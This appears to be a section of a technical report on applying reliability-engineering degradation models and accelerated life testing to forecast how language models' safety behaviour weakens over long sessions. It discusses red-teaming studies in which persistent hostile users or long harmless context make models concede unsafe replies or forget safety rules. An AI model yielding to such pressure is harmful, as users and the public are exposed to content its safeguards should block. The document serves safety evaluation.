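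Li and colleagues showed that a failure can have warning signs. They turned a Weibull model into a monitor that estimates the risk of failure over the next two turns, and tested it on 140 conversations not used to fit the model. In 76% of the conversations that failed, it raised an alert before the first wrong answer, typically two turns ahead. It also raised an alert in 19% of the conversations that didn't fail. A degradation test of refusals would need a signal that predicts unsafe replies as well as this one predicts wrong answers.

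The hazard can take quite different shapes in other tests. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) gave eight models a version of the marshmallow test, in which an agent can take a small reward at once or wait 20 steps for a larger one. Taking the small reward counted as failure. Over 84,540 runs, about 6% of agents took it at the first step, and the risk was low for most of the remaining steps.

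The models behind that average differed widely. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-3.1 had an early spike, and Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small had one peak early and another late. Agents told to act as a child had almost nine times the odds of failing at each step as agents told to act as an adult. The task has little to do with safety, but the results show that a single curve fitted to all models and users may not describe any of them.

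*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) also uses survival methods in red-teaming. It plots curves of the time to the first successful attack on an agent, counting time as the number of attack strategies tried. The curves therefore measure the attacker's search, not whether the agent's safety behaviour weakens with use.

### Errors that carry forward in long tasks

Studies of agents on long tasks measure accuracy, but they raise the same question of whether the hazard is constant or rising. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* tested nine models on artificial tasks in which each step depended on earlier ones, such as tracking account balances or following a hidden chain of links. If every step succeeds with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H. This constant-hazard formula fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet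 the paper treats the fall in accuracy within long runs as evidence of a rising hazard.

The two findings don't have to conflict. Agents rarely recovered from an error, and the average accuracy includes the steps they took after their first error. In a run of 32 steps, a constant hazard of 1.3% per step with no recovery would produce the same proportional fall in accuracy. To show that the hazard itself rises, a tester has to exclude every step after the first error.

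The study also tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of context length. Shortening the context made success fall faster as tasks grew longer, perhaps because it removed the agent's own earlier work. For these tasks, the number of dependent steps is a better unit of use than the number of tokens. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, however, the agent forgot safety rules even though it had no work to do during the harmless talk, which suggests that tokens are the better unit there. The right unit may therefore differ between behaviours.

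The paper's projections illustrate a problem with averages. With its stated mean reliability of 0.61 per step, the formula gives a 2% chance of completing 8 steps, but the paper reports 42%, and 24% for 100 steps. Averaging separate curves for each model and task could produce figures like these, because the most reliable combinations keep succeeding long after the others have failed.

How much performance falls on longer tasks also depends on the kind of work. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks and gave partial credit for unfinished work. From tasks that take a person less than five minutes to tasks that take over two hours, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. The short and long tasks are different tasks, and a long software task may be harder from its first step,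 so the fall doesn't prove that agents get worse as they work.

### How well a gamma process fits

A gamma process assumes that damage never reverses, but the evidence for this is poor. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5's unsafe rate was 12.4% after a long history, and one sentence from the user brought it back down to 1.0%. Software that found and restated the old rule cut Qwen3.5-4B's rate from 31.1% to 4.3%. Ding and colleagues restored a model's usual manner with a reminder of about 78 tokens, and the effect lasted for at least 100 further messages. Even an unrelated exchange about converting units helped a little.

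If reminders come at known moments, the tester can treat each one as a repair and start a new degradation path there. But ordinary users give reminders at unpredictable moments and in their own words, so a forecast based on sessions without reminders would overstate the risk.

The process also assumes independent steps, so the damage added in the next ten turns doesn't depend on the damage already done. But Salmani and Lewis suspect that a model's concessions make further ones more likely, and agents' uncorrected errors have a similar effect. Some sessions may also be more fragile than others, in which case a session that weakened quickly in its first ten turns will probably weaken quickly in the next ten. A tester with repeated measurements can check for such dependence by correlating early and late growth in damage across sessions. A clear correlation would rule out a single gamma process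 for all sessions, though a version with a separate rate for each session might still work.

The choice also depends on how the hazard changes with use. Steady wear towards a fixed threshold produces a hazard that starts low and rises. This pattern is most plausible for standing instructions in long sessions, such as a rule about backups that the user states once and the agent needs much later. Li and colleagues' results from repeated challenges also suggest a rising hazard, at least over eight rounds.

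A constant hazard is the natural choice for separate queries in fresh sessions. It may also suit behaviour that shifts within the first few steps and then remains stable, as the persona did in most of the Claude models. A tester can then estimate the failure rate after the shift without modelling wear, provided the test runs long enough to include a shift that starts late.

Under sustained pressure, the hazard probably falls across a group of sessions because the fragile ones fail early and the sturdy ones remain. The flattening rates in Salmani and Lewis's conversations are consistent with this, but confirming it would require the times to the first unsafe reply. If the hazard does fall, a Weibull model with k below 1, or a mixture of fragile and sturdy sessions, would be a better starting point than a gamma process with steady growth.

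Standing instructions are therefore the most promising case for a gamma process, but the existing data aren't enough to fit one. Shen and colleagues would need to test more history lengths and measure the failure probability several times within each session. Their scenarios already have a clear rule and a program that checks it, so this would mostly require more runs.

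## Fitting a gamma process and computing the failure time

Suppose a tester has run several hundred sessions and, in each one, measured every few turns how far a safety behaviour has weakened. The tester can fit a gamma process to these readings and use it to calculate the probability that the weakening will have reached the failure threshold by any given turn, including turns later than any in the test.

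### Wear in random steps

The process X(t) starts at zero and rises by random steps. The step between turn s and a later turn t, X(t) − X(s), follows a gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers and has two parameters, a shape and a scale. The shape of this step is A(t) − A(s), where A is an increasing function with A(0) = 0. The scale u is the same for every step, and steps over separate stretches of the session are independent. If a step has shape ΔA, the probability density of its size x is

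f(x) = x^(ΔA−1) e^(−x/u) / (Γ(ΔA) u^ΔA),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. The wear at turn t has mean u·A(t) and variance u²·A(t).

In an invented example, the shape grows by 0.1 per turn, the scale is 1 and the failure threshold is 10. Wear averages 0.1 per turn but accumulates unevenly. About two thirds of turns add less than 0.01. One turn in forty adds more than 1, and those turns produce about 40% of all the wear.

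The usual choice for wear that slows down or speeds up is A(t) = a·t^b. Wear slows if b is below 1, is steady if b = 1 and speeds up if b is above 1. *LAST-RAG* (2026) gives a discrete version in which the jth step has shape a(j^b − (j−1)^b). This version suits counting time in turns.

A forecast depends heavily on b. If the total shape at turn 50 is 5, as in the invented example, the probability of reaching the threshold by then is 2.9% whatever b is. By turn 100, the probability is 14% if b = 0.5, 46% if b = 1 and 99.7% if b = 2. An analyst can tell these cases apart from early readings, because the average wear at turn 10 would be 2.2, 1.0 and 0.2 respectively.

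Van Noortwijk and Pandey (2020), in *A stochastic deterioration process for time-dependent reliability analysis*, treat b as known and estimate only a and u. Nobody has established a value of b for a language model, so a tester has to estimate it as well. On Salmani and Lewis's medical request, the rise in GPT-OSS-20B's log-odds of failure was only a third larger by the 51st reply than by the sixth, after ten times as much use. This gives a rough estimate of about 0.12 for b, but it doesn't show that a power law is right, because a power law can be fitted to any two points.

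The model can represent a harsher test condition by making A(t) grow faster. *Accelerated degradation analysis for the quality of a system* (Ling, Tsui and Balakrishnan, 2015) uses a power law to relate stress to the wear of LEDs.

Abdel-Hameed (1975) introduced the gamma process to reliability engineering in *A Gamma Wear Process*, which related the life of a device to randomly accumulating wear. Singpurwalla (1995), in *Survival in Dynamic Environments*, reviewed models that derive failure times from wear and changing conditions. Lawless and Crowder (2004), in *Covariates and Random Effects in a Gamma Process Model*, allowed units to differ. According to van Noortwijk (2009), in *A survey of the application of gamma processes in maintenance*, engineers have increasingly used the process since 1975 to decide when to inspect and repair equipment. Applications include corroding steel coatings,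 brake pads and eroding breakwaters.

### The chance of reaching the threshold

The failure time T is the first-passage time, the moment when X(t) first reaches the threshold D. Because the path never falls, it has reached D by turn t exactly when it is at or above D at turn t. So

P(T ≤ t) = P(X(t) ≥ D),

and the tester needs only the distribution of the wear at turn t, not the route it took. If the path could fall, the tester would also have to count sessions that had crossed the threshold and come back.

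When A(t) is a whole number k, the probability is a short sum:

P(T ≤ t) = e^(−D/u) [1 + D/u + (D/u)²/2! + … + (D/u)^(k−1)/(k−1)!].

In the invented example, the shape at turn 50 is 5, and the sum is

e^(−10) (1 + 10 + 50 + 166.7 + 416.7) = 0.0000454 × 644.3 ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9%. The same calculation gives about 0.005% by turn 10, 0.05% by turn 20 and 46% by turn 100. For other shapes, statistical software computes the probability from the incomplete gamma function.

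The hazard rises steeply over a session. The chance of failing at the next turn is about 0.0015% after ten turns without a failure, and about 2.3% after 100.

If someone measures a live session's wear, that measurement is more informative than the session's age. *The Gamma process and its generalizations* (Pulcini, 2016) shows that, under a gamma process, the remaining life depends on the current wear only through its distance from the threshold. In the invented example, a session at turn 50 has a 10% chance of failing by turn 100 if its wear is 2, a 44% chance if its wear is 5, and a 95% chance if its wear is 8. An operator could use such readings to decide when to repeat a safety rule or open a new session.

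A fixed threshold may be too simple for a language model, whose first harmful reply can come before or after its degradation crosses the threshold. *Shock and Wear Models* (Abdel-Hameed, 1977) summarises Abdel-Hameed's more general model, in which a device survives an amount of wear x with probability φ(x). The probability of surviving to time t is then the expected value of φ(X(t)), where X(t) is the wear at time t.

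The choice of φ can remove the rising hazard. Suppose a session fails at a random level of wear, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 10, rather than at exactly 10. The chance of surviving t turns is then 1.1^(−0.1t), so the hazard is constant at about 0.95% per turn. By turn 20, 17% of sessions would have failed, compared with 0.05% under the fixed threshold. Wear accumulates in the same way in both cases, but under the exponential rule each additional unit is equally dangerous regardless of how much wear came before. A tester therefore needs evidence of how the wear measure relates to actual failures, as well as how it grows.

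### From one session to a million

A forecast for a deployed model combines the failure probability at each session length with the number of sessions of that length. Suppose that, of a million sessions like those in the invented example, 95% last 20 turns and 5% last 100. The expected numbers of failures are

950,000 × 0.0005 ≈ 470 and 50,000 × 0.458 ≈ 22,900.

The long sessions are a twentieth of the total, but they produce 98% of the failures.

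The average session lasts 24 turns. A forecaster who assumed that every session was this long would calculate a failure probability of about 0.1% and predict about 1,050 failures, less than a twentieth of the correct figure. The average time to failure, about 105 turns, is no more helpful because it is longer than any of the sessions.

The long-run rate therefore depends on the tail of session lengths, which the developer must take from usage records. If long sessions made up 6% of the total instead of 5%, there would be about 4,600 more failures, nearly ten times as many as all the short sessions produce. The calculation also assumes that a session's length is independent of how fast it wears. If people who push a model towards something harmful also tend to stay longer, the long sessions will wear faster than average and the forecast will be too low.

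### Estimating the shape and scale

To fit the model, the tester looks for the values of a, b and u that make the observed steps most probable. If Δxᵢⱼ is the jth step in session i and ΔAⱼ is its shape, the likelihood is the product of the densities of all the steps,

L(a, b, u) = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ f(Δxᵢⱼ; ΔAⱼ, u).

Software finds the maximum numerically. With steady wear and equally spaced readings, the estimates depend on only two summaries of the data, the arithmetic mean m and the geometric mean g of the steps. If κ is the shape of one step, the best estimates satisfy

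κu = m and ln κ − ψ(κ) = ln(m/g),

where ψ is the derivative of ln Γ. The arithmetic mean fixes the average speed of wear, and the ratio m/g measures how unevenly it arrives. If all steps are nearly equal, the ratio is close to 1 and κ is large. For ten-turn steps in the invented example, the ratio would be about 1.8.

If any step is zero, the geometric mean is also zero and the estimate of κ falls to zero. Every step of a gamma process is greater than zero, but the running maximum has a zero step whenever the original measure dips. One remedy is to treat a zero step as too small to detect and use the probability of a step below the detection limit in the likelihood instead of the density.

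*Online Bayesian prediction of remaining useful life for gamma degradation process* (Xu, 2022) fits the steady version to data from 15 lasers run at 80°C. As a laser ages, it needs more current to give the same light. The testers recorded this increase every 250 hours for 4,000 hours and counted a laser as failed once it reached 10%. The fitted shape is about 0.031 per hour and the scale is about 0.065 percentage points. Xu estimates that 88% of such lasers would last 4,500 hours, with a 95% interval from 74% to 96%.

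The fitted process describes the typical laser well but not the weak ones. Under it, a laser's increase at 4,000 hours would be about 8.1%, give or take 0.7 percentage points, and only about 0.6% of lasers would have failed. In fact, three of the 15 lasers, or 20%, had failed by then.

### Sessions that wear at different speeds

A likely reason is that some lasers wear faster than others throughout their lives. A single gamma process can't represent this because its steps are independent, so over many steps the large and small ones average out and every unit ends up with similar wear. Statisticians allow for lasting differences by adding a random effect, which gives each unit its own parameter value drawn from a common distribution. Xu then considers a version in which all units share the same shape parameter but each has its own scale parameter.

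Among AI sessions, such differences could come from the user, the subject or the system instructions. Suppose that half the sessions in the invented example have a scale of 0.5 and the other half a scale of 1.5, which leaves the average speed of wear unchanged. By turn 100, 43% of sessions will have failed, compared with 46% if all sessions had the same scale. By turn 20, 0.49% will have failed instead of 0.05%, practically all of them from the faster half. The 950,000 short sessions would therefore produce about 4,600 failures rather than 470. A forecast that ignores differences between sessions can be nearly correct for long sessions but ten times too low for short ones.

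The likelihood becomes harder to compute because the tester doesn't know any session's scale. For each session, the tester multiplies the densities of its steps for one possible scale, then averages the result over all possible scales. Lawless and Crowder let the reciprocal of the scale follow a gamma distribution, so the average has an exact formula. Larger models often have no such formula. *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026) tracks several kinds of damage at once, with one random factor per unit that affects all of that unit's steps, and the likelihood contains nested integrals. The paper maximises this likelihood with an EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating the hidden quantities and updating the parameters.

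A random effect on the scale can describe a session that is fragile throughout. If one hostile message makes a sturdy session fragile from then on, the scale changes partway through, and the tester needs a different model.

### Noise that looks like recovery

Real measurements also contain error. If one reading is too high and the next too low, the measured step may be negative even though the true wear increased.

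Suppose the tester in the invented example takes a reading every ten turns, with a typical error of 0.5, or a twentieth of the threshold. The true wear between readings averages 1, but measurement error will make about one in five of the measured changes negative. This much error is realistic. If the measure is the log-odds of failure and the true failure probability is 10%, an estimate from 50 copies of the context has a typical error of 0.47.

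A gamma process cannot decrease, so a single negative step makes the likelihood of the whole data set zero. Deleting the negative steps would exaggerate the wear. The tester could instead match the mean and variance of all the measured steps, but the noise would add to the variance. With a measurement error of 0.5, the variance of a ten-turn step would appear as 1.5 instead of 1. The fitted process would then have larger and rarer jumps than the true one, and the predicted failure probability at turn 20 would be 0.28% instead of 0.05%.

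It is better to model measurement error separately from the true wear, as Leadbetter and colleagues do. Failure occurs when the true wear crosses the threshold, so an unusually high reading alone does not count as a failure.

Separating measurement error from real jumps in wear requires enough readings. In a simulation with a true error of 4, Leadbetter and colleagues recovered the original settings from 20 readings of one path. When they kept only ten of those readings, the most probable error was about 11 and the estimated path was nearly straight, because the model treated real jumps in wear as measurement error. This mistake is dangerous in a forecast because a smoother path implies fewer early failures.

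Leadbetter and colleagues use the same normal distribution for the error in every reading. This doesn't suit refusal counts, because the error in the log-odds grows as failures become rarer. A tester can instead model the number of failures among the copies with a binomial distribution. A reading of zero failures out of 50 is then evidence that the failure probability is low, rather than a log-odds of minus infinity.

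### If the behaviour can recover

The steps of a Wiener process follow a normal distribution, so some are negative. The process therefore suits a safety behaviour that weakens and recovers in small, irregular amounts.

Since a Wiener path can cross the threshold and return below it, the simple formula for the gamma process no longer works. For a Wiener process with average drift μ per turn and variance σ² per turn, the probability of having crossed by turn t is

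Φ((μt − D)/(σ√t)) + e^(2μD/σ²) Φ(−(D + μt)/(σ√t)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second term accounts for paths that have crossed and come back.

Like the gamma process, the inverse Gaussian process only rises, so the formula P(T ≤ t) = P(X(t) ≥ D) still holds. Its steps follow an inverse Gaussian distribution, which is also skewed but has a heavier tail than the gamma. *Bivariate inverse Gaussian degradation processes with shared random effects* (2026) applies the process to fatigue cracks and transforms the time scale to account for wear whose rate changes.

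The choice between these processes may seem minor. Clark and colleagues fitted all three to one data set and found no clear evidence in favour of any. But they can disagree enormously about early failures. If all three have the mean and variance of the invented example, 0.1 per turn for each, their failure probabilities are:

| Failed by turn | Gamma | Inverse Gaussian | Wiener |
|---|---|---|---|
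| 20 | 0.05% | 0.17% | 0.000001% |
| 50 | 2.9% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 46% | 44% | 56% |

The three processes give roughly the same forecast at turn 100, where failures are common enough to observe. At turn 20, the forecast for 950,000 short sessions is about 470 failures with the gamma process, 1,600 with the inverse Gaussian and practically none with the Wiener. A test with a few hundred sessions can't show which is right, because early failures depend on rare large steps that may not occur in so few sessions. For short sessions, the tester should count failures directly in a large sample rather than rely on the fitted curve.

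*Unified Modelling of Infrastructure Asset Performance Deterioration* (2025) handles measures with a ceiling, such as a failure probability, by transforming a gamma process so that it levels off below a fixed limit. The first-passage probability is still easy to compute, but the steps are no longer independent, because the measure has less room to rise as it nears the limit.

Existing wear may also speed up further wear, as it would if one concession made a language model more likely to make another. For this case, Pulcini models the amount of use needed to reach each level of wear as a gamma process, rather than the wear after a given amount of use. The rate of wear can then depend on the wear already accumulated, and the remaining life follows a gamma distribution.

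Clark and colleagues prefer the simpler general path model for most purposes. It describes each unit's wear as a smooth curve with its own parameters, plus measurement error, and handles curved trends and changing conditions more easily. But because it treats all irregularity as error around the curve, it may understate the uncertainty in the failure times. A tester can check for this by sampling an AI model repeatedly. If the readings scatter more widely than sampling error would explain, the wear itself is irregular.

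### Checking the fitted process

To check the fit, the tester can calculate, for each observed step, the probability that the fitted process would produce a step no larger than that one. If the model is right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and show no trend with turn number. If late steps mostly have high probabilities, wear is speeding up more than the model allows, and an extrapolation to longer sessions will be too optimistic.

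Pulcini also recommends checking the ratio of variance to mean. In a gamma process, the wear at turn t has mean u·A(t) and variance u²·A(t) across sessions, so the ratio is always u, whatever the shape of A. The ratio was not constant for four metal specimens in a sliding-wear test. Their mean wear grew roughly as the 0.16 power of use while the variance grew as the 0.69 power, and a statistical test rejected the gamma process (p = 0.00003). An inverse Gaussian process would not have fitted either, because its ratio is also constant.

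Whether the ratio rises or falls over a session can suggest what is wrong. Measurement error makes it fall, because the error adds the same variance at every turn and so matters most early on, when there is little wear. Lasting differences between sessions make it rise; with scales of 0.5 and 1.5 in the invented example, it would go from 1.75 at turn 20 to 3.75 at turn 100.

A model that fits the observed turns well may still forecast poorly, so the tester should hold back some data to check its predictions. Leadbetter and colleagues did this with crack measurements from ten electronic devices. They left out each device in turn to test predictions for a new unit, and each device's last reading to test predictions for a unit already in use. In both tests, a single process for all devices predicted slightly better than models that allowed devices to differ. The laser data suggest the opposite,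 so a tester shouldn't assume that either kind of model will predict better for AI sessions.

Leaving out one reading tests only a short extrapolation. A developer who wants to predict wear at turn 100 from sessions of 50 turns could test the model by fitting it to the first 25 turns and predicting the rest. The forecast should cover the whole distribution of wear as well as the average, since most failures in short sessions come from the upper tail.

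Last, the tester compares the gamma process with a constant hazard. *A Stochastic Characterization of Wear-out for Components and Systems* (Birnbaum, Esary and Marshall, 1966) describes a constant hazard as the accepted model of no wear. If the constant hazard predicts the held-out turns equally well, the tester has no reason to use the more complicated gamma process.

In the invented example, a constant hazard that matches the 0.05% failure rate at turn 20 would predict 0.25% by turn 100, or 125 failures in the 50,000 long sessions, compared with 22,900 under the gamma process. A constant hazard that matches the 46% at turn 100 would predict 11.5% by turn 20, or about 109,000 failures in the short sessions, compared with 470 under the gamma process.

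Short sessions alone would hardly distinguish the two models. A thousand sessions of 20 turns would probably contain at most one failure, which is compatible with either model. But for ten sessions of 100 turns, the gamma process predicts between four and five failures, while the constant hazard fitted at turn 20 predicts almost none.

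## Choosing a stress and relating it to ordinary use

A gamma process fitted to a stress test describes degradation under that stress. To forecast failure rates in ordinary use, the tester also needs to know how much the stress sped up the degradation. A stress is suitable if the tester can set it to several known levels, if raising it causes the same failure as ordinary use, and if there is good reason to trust the link function used to convert the results to ordinary conditions.

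### Finding weaknesses and estimating life

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Product Accelerated Testing* (2023), which adopts an international standard from 2013, divides accelerated tests into three types. Type A tests are meant to find weaknesses. Types B and C both predict failures in normal use, type B by raising the stress and type C by applying the normal load more often or leaving out idle time.

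The best-known type A test is HALT, in which engineers expose a product to rising temperature and vibration until it stops working or breaks. They used to say HALT stood for "highly accelerated life test". The Bureau calls this an error and replaces "life" with "limit", because the test measures how much stress a product can bear, not how long it will last.

Escobar and Meeker argue against predicting performance in normal use from a type A test because engineers fix the weak part afterwards, so customers get a different product from the one that failed. The test may also produce a failure that would never occur in actual use. They cite a case in which engineers made a costly effort to remove such a failure.

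The same is true of much red-teaming. When red-teamers find an attack that works, the developer may train the model to resist it, and users then get the retrained model. Ordinary users might never have tried the attack, but a malicious user can recreate the test conditions on purpose. An AI developer therefore has more reason than a hardware maker to fix failures that ordinary use would not cause.

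The National Research Council treats accelerated life testing as applicable only to hardware, but the Bureau's standard also covers software. Type C is easier to apply to AI models, because a tester can run many ordinary sessions and doesn't need a link function, which Type B requires.

### Three link functions

If r(s) is the speed of wear at stress s, and s₀ is the ordinary level, the acceleration factor is r(s)/r(s₀). When the stress is heat, engineers usually use the Arrhenius link,

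r(T) = γ e^(−E/(kT)),

where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and γ depends on the material. E is the activation energy, the minimum energy that molecules need in order to react. The acceleration factor between an ordinary temperature T₀ and a test temperature T is then exp[(E/k)(1/T₀ − 1/T)].

Physics supports this link because many products degrade through a chemical reaction, and heat increases the share of molecules with enough energy to react. Svante Arrhenius found the formula from measurements in the late 1800s, and Henry Eyring later derived a closely related one from theory. Engineers still have to know E. Escobar and Meeker describe an adhesive designed for 50°C and tested at 120°C. E was estimated from experience to be between 0.4 and 0.6 electronvolts, so the acceleration factor could be anything from 13 to 46. If two reactions with different activation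 energies contribute to the failure, the formula no longer describes the overall rate.

For voltage and pressure, engineers often use the inverse-power link, in which lifetime is proportional to 1/s^β. The acceleration factor is

(s/s₀)^β.

The main support for the inverse power law is long experience with similar materials. In one test of generator insulation designed for 120 volts per millimetre, the estimate of the exponent β was 9, so insulation at 170 volts per millimetre would fail about 23 times sooner than at 120. With β = 7 the factor would be 11, and with β = 11 it would be 46. None of the 15 samples at 170 volts per millimetre failed during the test, so the estimate came from the samples at higher voltages.

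In the log-linear link, ln r(s) = α + βs, each extra unit of stress multiplies the speed of wear by the same amount. The acceleration factor relative to stress s₀ is e^(β(s−s₀)). Engineers have used this form to model the effect of voltage on glass capacitors. At zero stress, the log-linear link still gives some wear, while the inverse-power link gives none.

No comparable theory explains how pressure from a user changes a language model's refusals. Any link between an AI stress test and ordinary use is therefore empirical, and nobody has the decades of experience with similar models that could substitute for a theory.

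### What the stress speeds up

A stress that multiplies the hazard by ten makes failures come ten times sooner only if the hazard is constant over time. With a Weibull distribution whose shape parameter is 2, a stress must multiply the hazard by 100 to bring failures ten times sooner. For a gamma process in which average wear grows as t^b, multiplying the speed of wear by c makes the process reach the threshold c^(1/b) times sooner. Doubling the speed of wear therefore brings failure four times sooner if b = 0.5, and about 300 times sooner if b = 0.12, the rough estimate from Salmani and Lewis's hostile conversations. Applying the link to the speed of wear and recalculating the failure times is safer than multiplying every lifetime by one factor.

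A stress may also cause earlier failures without adding wear. Insulation breaks down when its strength falls below the applied voltage, so a higher voltage causes failure at an earlier point in the same decline. A skilled attacker might likewise succeed against a model that has weakened only a little. In the invented example from the previous section, the shape grows by 0.1 per turn, the scale is 1 and the threshold is 10. Doubling the speed of wear would make 46% of sessions fail by turn 50, and halving the threshold would make 44% fail. A tester who only counted failures could hardly tell these cases apart, but one who measured wear at that turn would find an average of 10 in the first and 5 in the second.

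### Two links that fit the same data

The choice of link can affect the forecast more than anything else. In an extension of the invented example, the tester runs sessions at stress levels 4 and 8, with ordinary use at level 1. The shape grows by 0.4 per turn at level 4 and by 0.8 per turn at level 8.

The simplest reading is that wear is proportional to stress, which is the inverse-power link with β = 1. The rate at level 1 is then 0.1 per turn. With a log-linear link, the same data imply that wear doubles for every four units of stress. Level 1 is three units below level 4, so the rate there is

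0.4 × 2^(−3/4) ≈ 0.24.

Both links pass exactly through the two measured rates. The tester could also assume that the logarithm of the rate is linear in the square root of the stress, which gives an answer in between:

| Link | Rate at level 8 | At level 4 | At level 2 | At level 1 | Failed by turn 50 at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.9% |
| Square-root | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 29% |
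| Log-linear | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 68% |

The difference is even larger for short sessions. Of 950,000 sessions that last 20 turns, about 470 would fail under the proportional link and about 22,000 under the log-linear link. More sessions at levels 4 and 8 would not help choose between the links, because any link with two free constants can fit two levels perfectly.

Real tests have the same problem. Escobar and Meeker describe a fatigue test of springs in which the stress was the distance of compression. They used the Box–Cox transformations, a family of links that runs smoothly from the inverse-power link to the log-linear one. They estimated that 10% of springs would fail by 900 million cycles under the inverse-power link and by 84 million under the log-linear link. The data favoured the inverse-power link but could not rule out the log-linear one. The engineers knew from similar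 springs and materials that the inverse-power link was probably nearly right, and could treat 84 million as a cautious estimate. Testers of AI models have no such experience, so the forecast in the invented example should be a range from about 3% to 68%.

### How high stress misleads

Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list extreme extrapolation and predicting life from highly accelerated life tests (HALT) among the pitfalls of accelerated testing. Escobar and Meeker quote the engineer Evans, who wrote in 1991 that acceleration factors of 10 "are not unreasonable" but that much larger ones tend to be "figments of the imagination". Red-team tests can far exceed a factor of 10. If an attack succeeds half the time and the ordinary failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the acceleration factor is 50,000.

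A stress that makes failures ten times as common would still be useful. If failures occur in 1 in 100,000 replies under ordinary conditions, a tester needs a million replies to see about ten of them, but only 100,000 under that stress.

Very high stress can also introduce a new kind of failure. In a test of insulation for electromagnets, the samples at the highest voltage did not follow the pattern of the others, probably because heat built up in them. In a test of LEDs, a new kind of failure appeared at the harshest combination of temperature and current. Engineers at first included those results and got physically impossible estimates of life in ordinary use. An AI tester might see something similar with a very long or garbled attack that makes the model write nonsense. If the tester counts nonsense as a failure, the failure rate will rise for a reason that has little to do with refusals.

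A failure that is common under stress can hide one that matters more in ordinary use. Escobar and Meeker warn that different failures may accelerate at different rates. For example, a model might break a safety rule either by giving in to pressure or by forgetting the rule. Suppose that in ordinary use, the chance per turn is 1 in 100,000 for giving in and 1 in 1,000 for forgetting. A hostile simulated user raises the chance of giving in to 1 in 5 and leaves forgetting unchanged. If each session ends at its first failure, only about one failure in 200 will come from forgetting, and a test of 100 sessions will probably contain none. A tester who sees none would then predict an ordinary failure rate about a hundred times too low, even if they knew exactly how stress changes the chance of giving in.

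To avoid this, the tester can classify failures by cause and test each kind under a stress that brings it on. For forgotten rules, that stress might be long stretches of harmless conversation with no hostile user, as in Shen and colleagues' experiment. The National Research Council recommends accelerated tests mainly where one kind of failure predominates and depends on one kind of stress. For the same reason, it favours testing components over whole systems, and Meeker and colleagues list system-level tests as a pitfall. A deployed AI product may combine a model, a filter and a human who approves certain actions, and each can fail in its own way.

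Combining stresses is also difficult because the effect of one may depend on the level of another. In one hardware example, adding such an interaction to the model improved its fit to the test data, but the model then predicted that products would fail sooner in ordinary use than in the test. Escobar and Meeker generally prefer simple models with the right shape.

### Sampling temperature

Sampling temperature is the easiest stress to apply to a language model, because the tester only has to change one number. The formula for the relative probability of two candidate words resembles the Arrhenius link. If g is the gap between the scores the model gives the two words, the less likely word has e^(−g/T) times the probability of the other, where T is the sampling temperature. A word that is 100 times less likely than another at temperature 1 is 10,000 times less likely at temperature 0.5.

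A higher temperature makes an unsafe reply more likely if the model usually begins with a refusal, but makes a refusal more likely if the model usually complies. The model also samples many words in a reply, and each one affects the text that follows, so the formula for one word doesn't give the failure rate of a whole reply.

Broadwater tested this stress with Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST). The main comparison covered GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. It used about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud, privacy violations and weapons. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, and Broadwater reviewed 100 judgements by hand. APST assumes no wear, so "accelerated" refers only to how quickly it gathers evidence.

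GPT-OSS-20B was the only model whose failure rate changed noticeably with temperature, falling from about 0.08 at temperature 0 to about 0.03 at 0.8. This is an acceleration factor of about 0.4. The Bureau of Indian Standards requires a factor above 1 for a test to count as accelerated, so temperature was not an accelerating stress for this model.

Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures at temperature 0 were gibberish rather than harmful answers. Gibberish made up 6.1% of all replies, while 1.3% were harmful and 0.5% avoided the request without refusing it, for a total failure rate of 7.8%. At temperature 0.8, the failure rate was about 5 percentage points lower. Even the loss of every harmful and evasive reply would explain less than 2 points of that fall, so gibberish must have become much rarer, perhaps because a model that always picks the most likely word can get stuck repeating itself.

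The rate of harmful replies could have risen or fallen. Broadwater breaks the failures down by type only at temperature 0, and the 3% total at temperature 0.8 is consistent with a harmful share that more than doubled or one that fell to zero. A tester who wants to forecast harm would need to estimate the effect of temperature on harmful replies alone.

There is also usually little need to extrapolate from one temperature to another. A developer who sets the temperature of a deployed product can run the test at that value.

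### More attempts

Asking the same question many times is a type C test, because the load stays ordinary and only its frequency rises. If the attempts are independent, the formula for the probability of at least one failure in many queries relates the test results to ordinary use, so the tester doesn't have to guess the form of that relationship.

The formula can give the wrong estimate if testers record only whether each query ever failed, rather than the result of every attempt. If every query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, 100 attempts per query will produce at least one failure for 9.5% of queries. If instead 1% of queries fail one time in ten and the rest never fail, the average is still 1 in 1,000, but 100 attempts per query will produce a failure for only 1% of queries. A tester who knew only that 1% of queries had failed, and assumed that all queries were alike, would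 estimate the elicitation probability at 1 in 10,000.

Using the system more often must also not change what happens in each use. A toaster has to cool down between cycles, or the accumulated heat will alter its life. The Bureau of Indian Standards gives a software example, in which the next signal arrives before a sequence has finished. For a language model, each attempt should start from the same context, with no memory of earlier ones. Otherwise the tester is increasing persistence as well as the number of attempts.

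### A more persistent user

A simulated user who keeps pressing for something dangerous could provide a real type B stress. Its level might be measured by the share of turns in which the user returns to the dangerous request, set at 10%, 25%, 50% or 100%. The tester could then compare wear after the same number of turns under different levels of pressure. The number of hostile turns is a poor measure of the stress level, because turns are already the unit of use in the degradation model.

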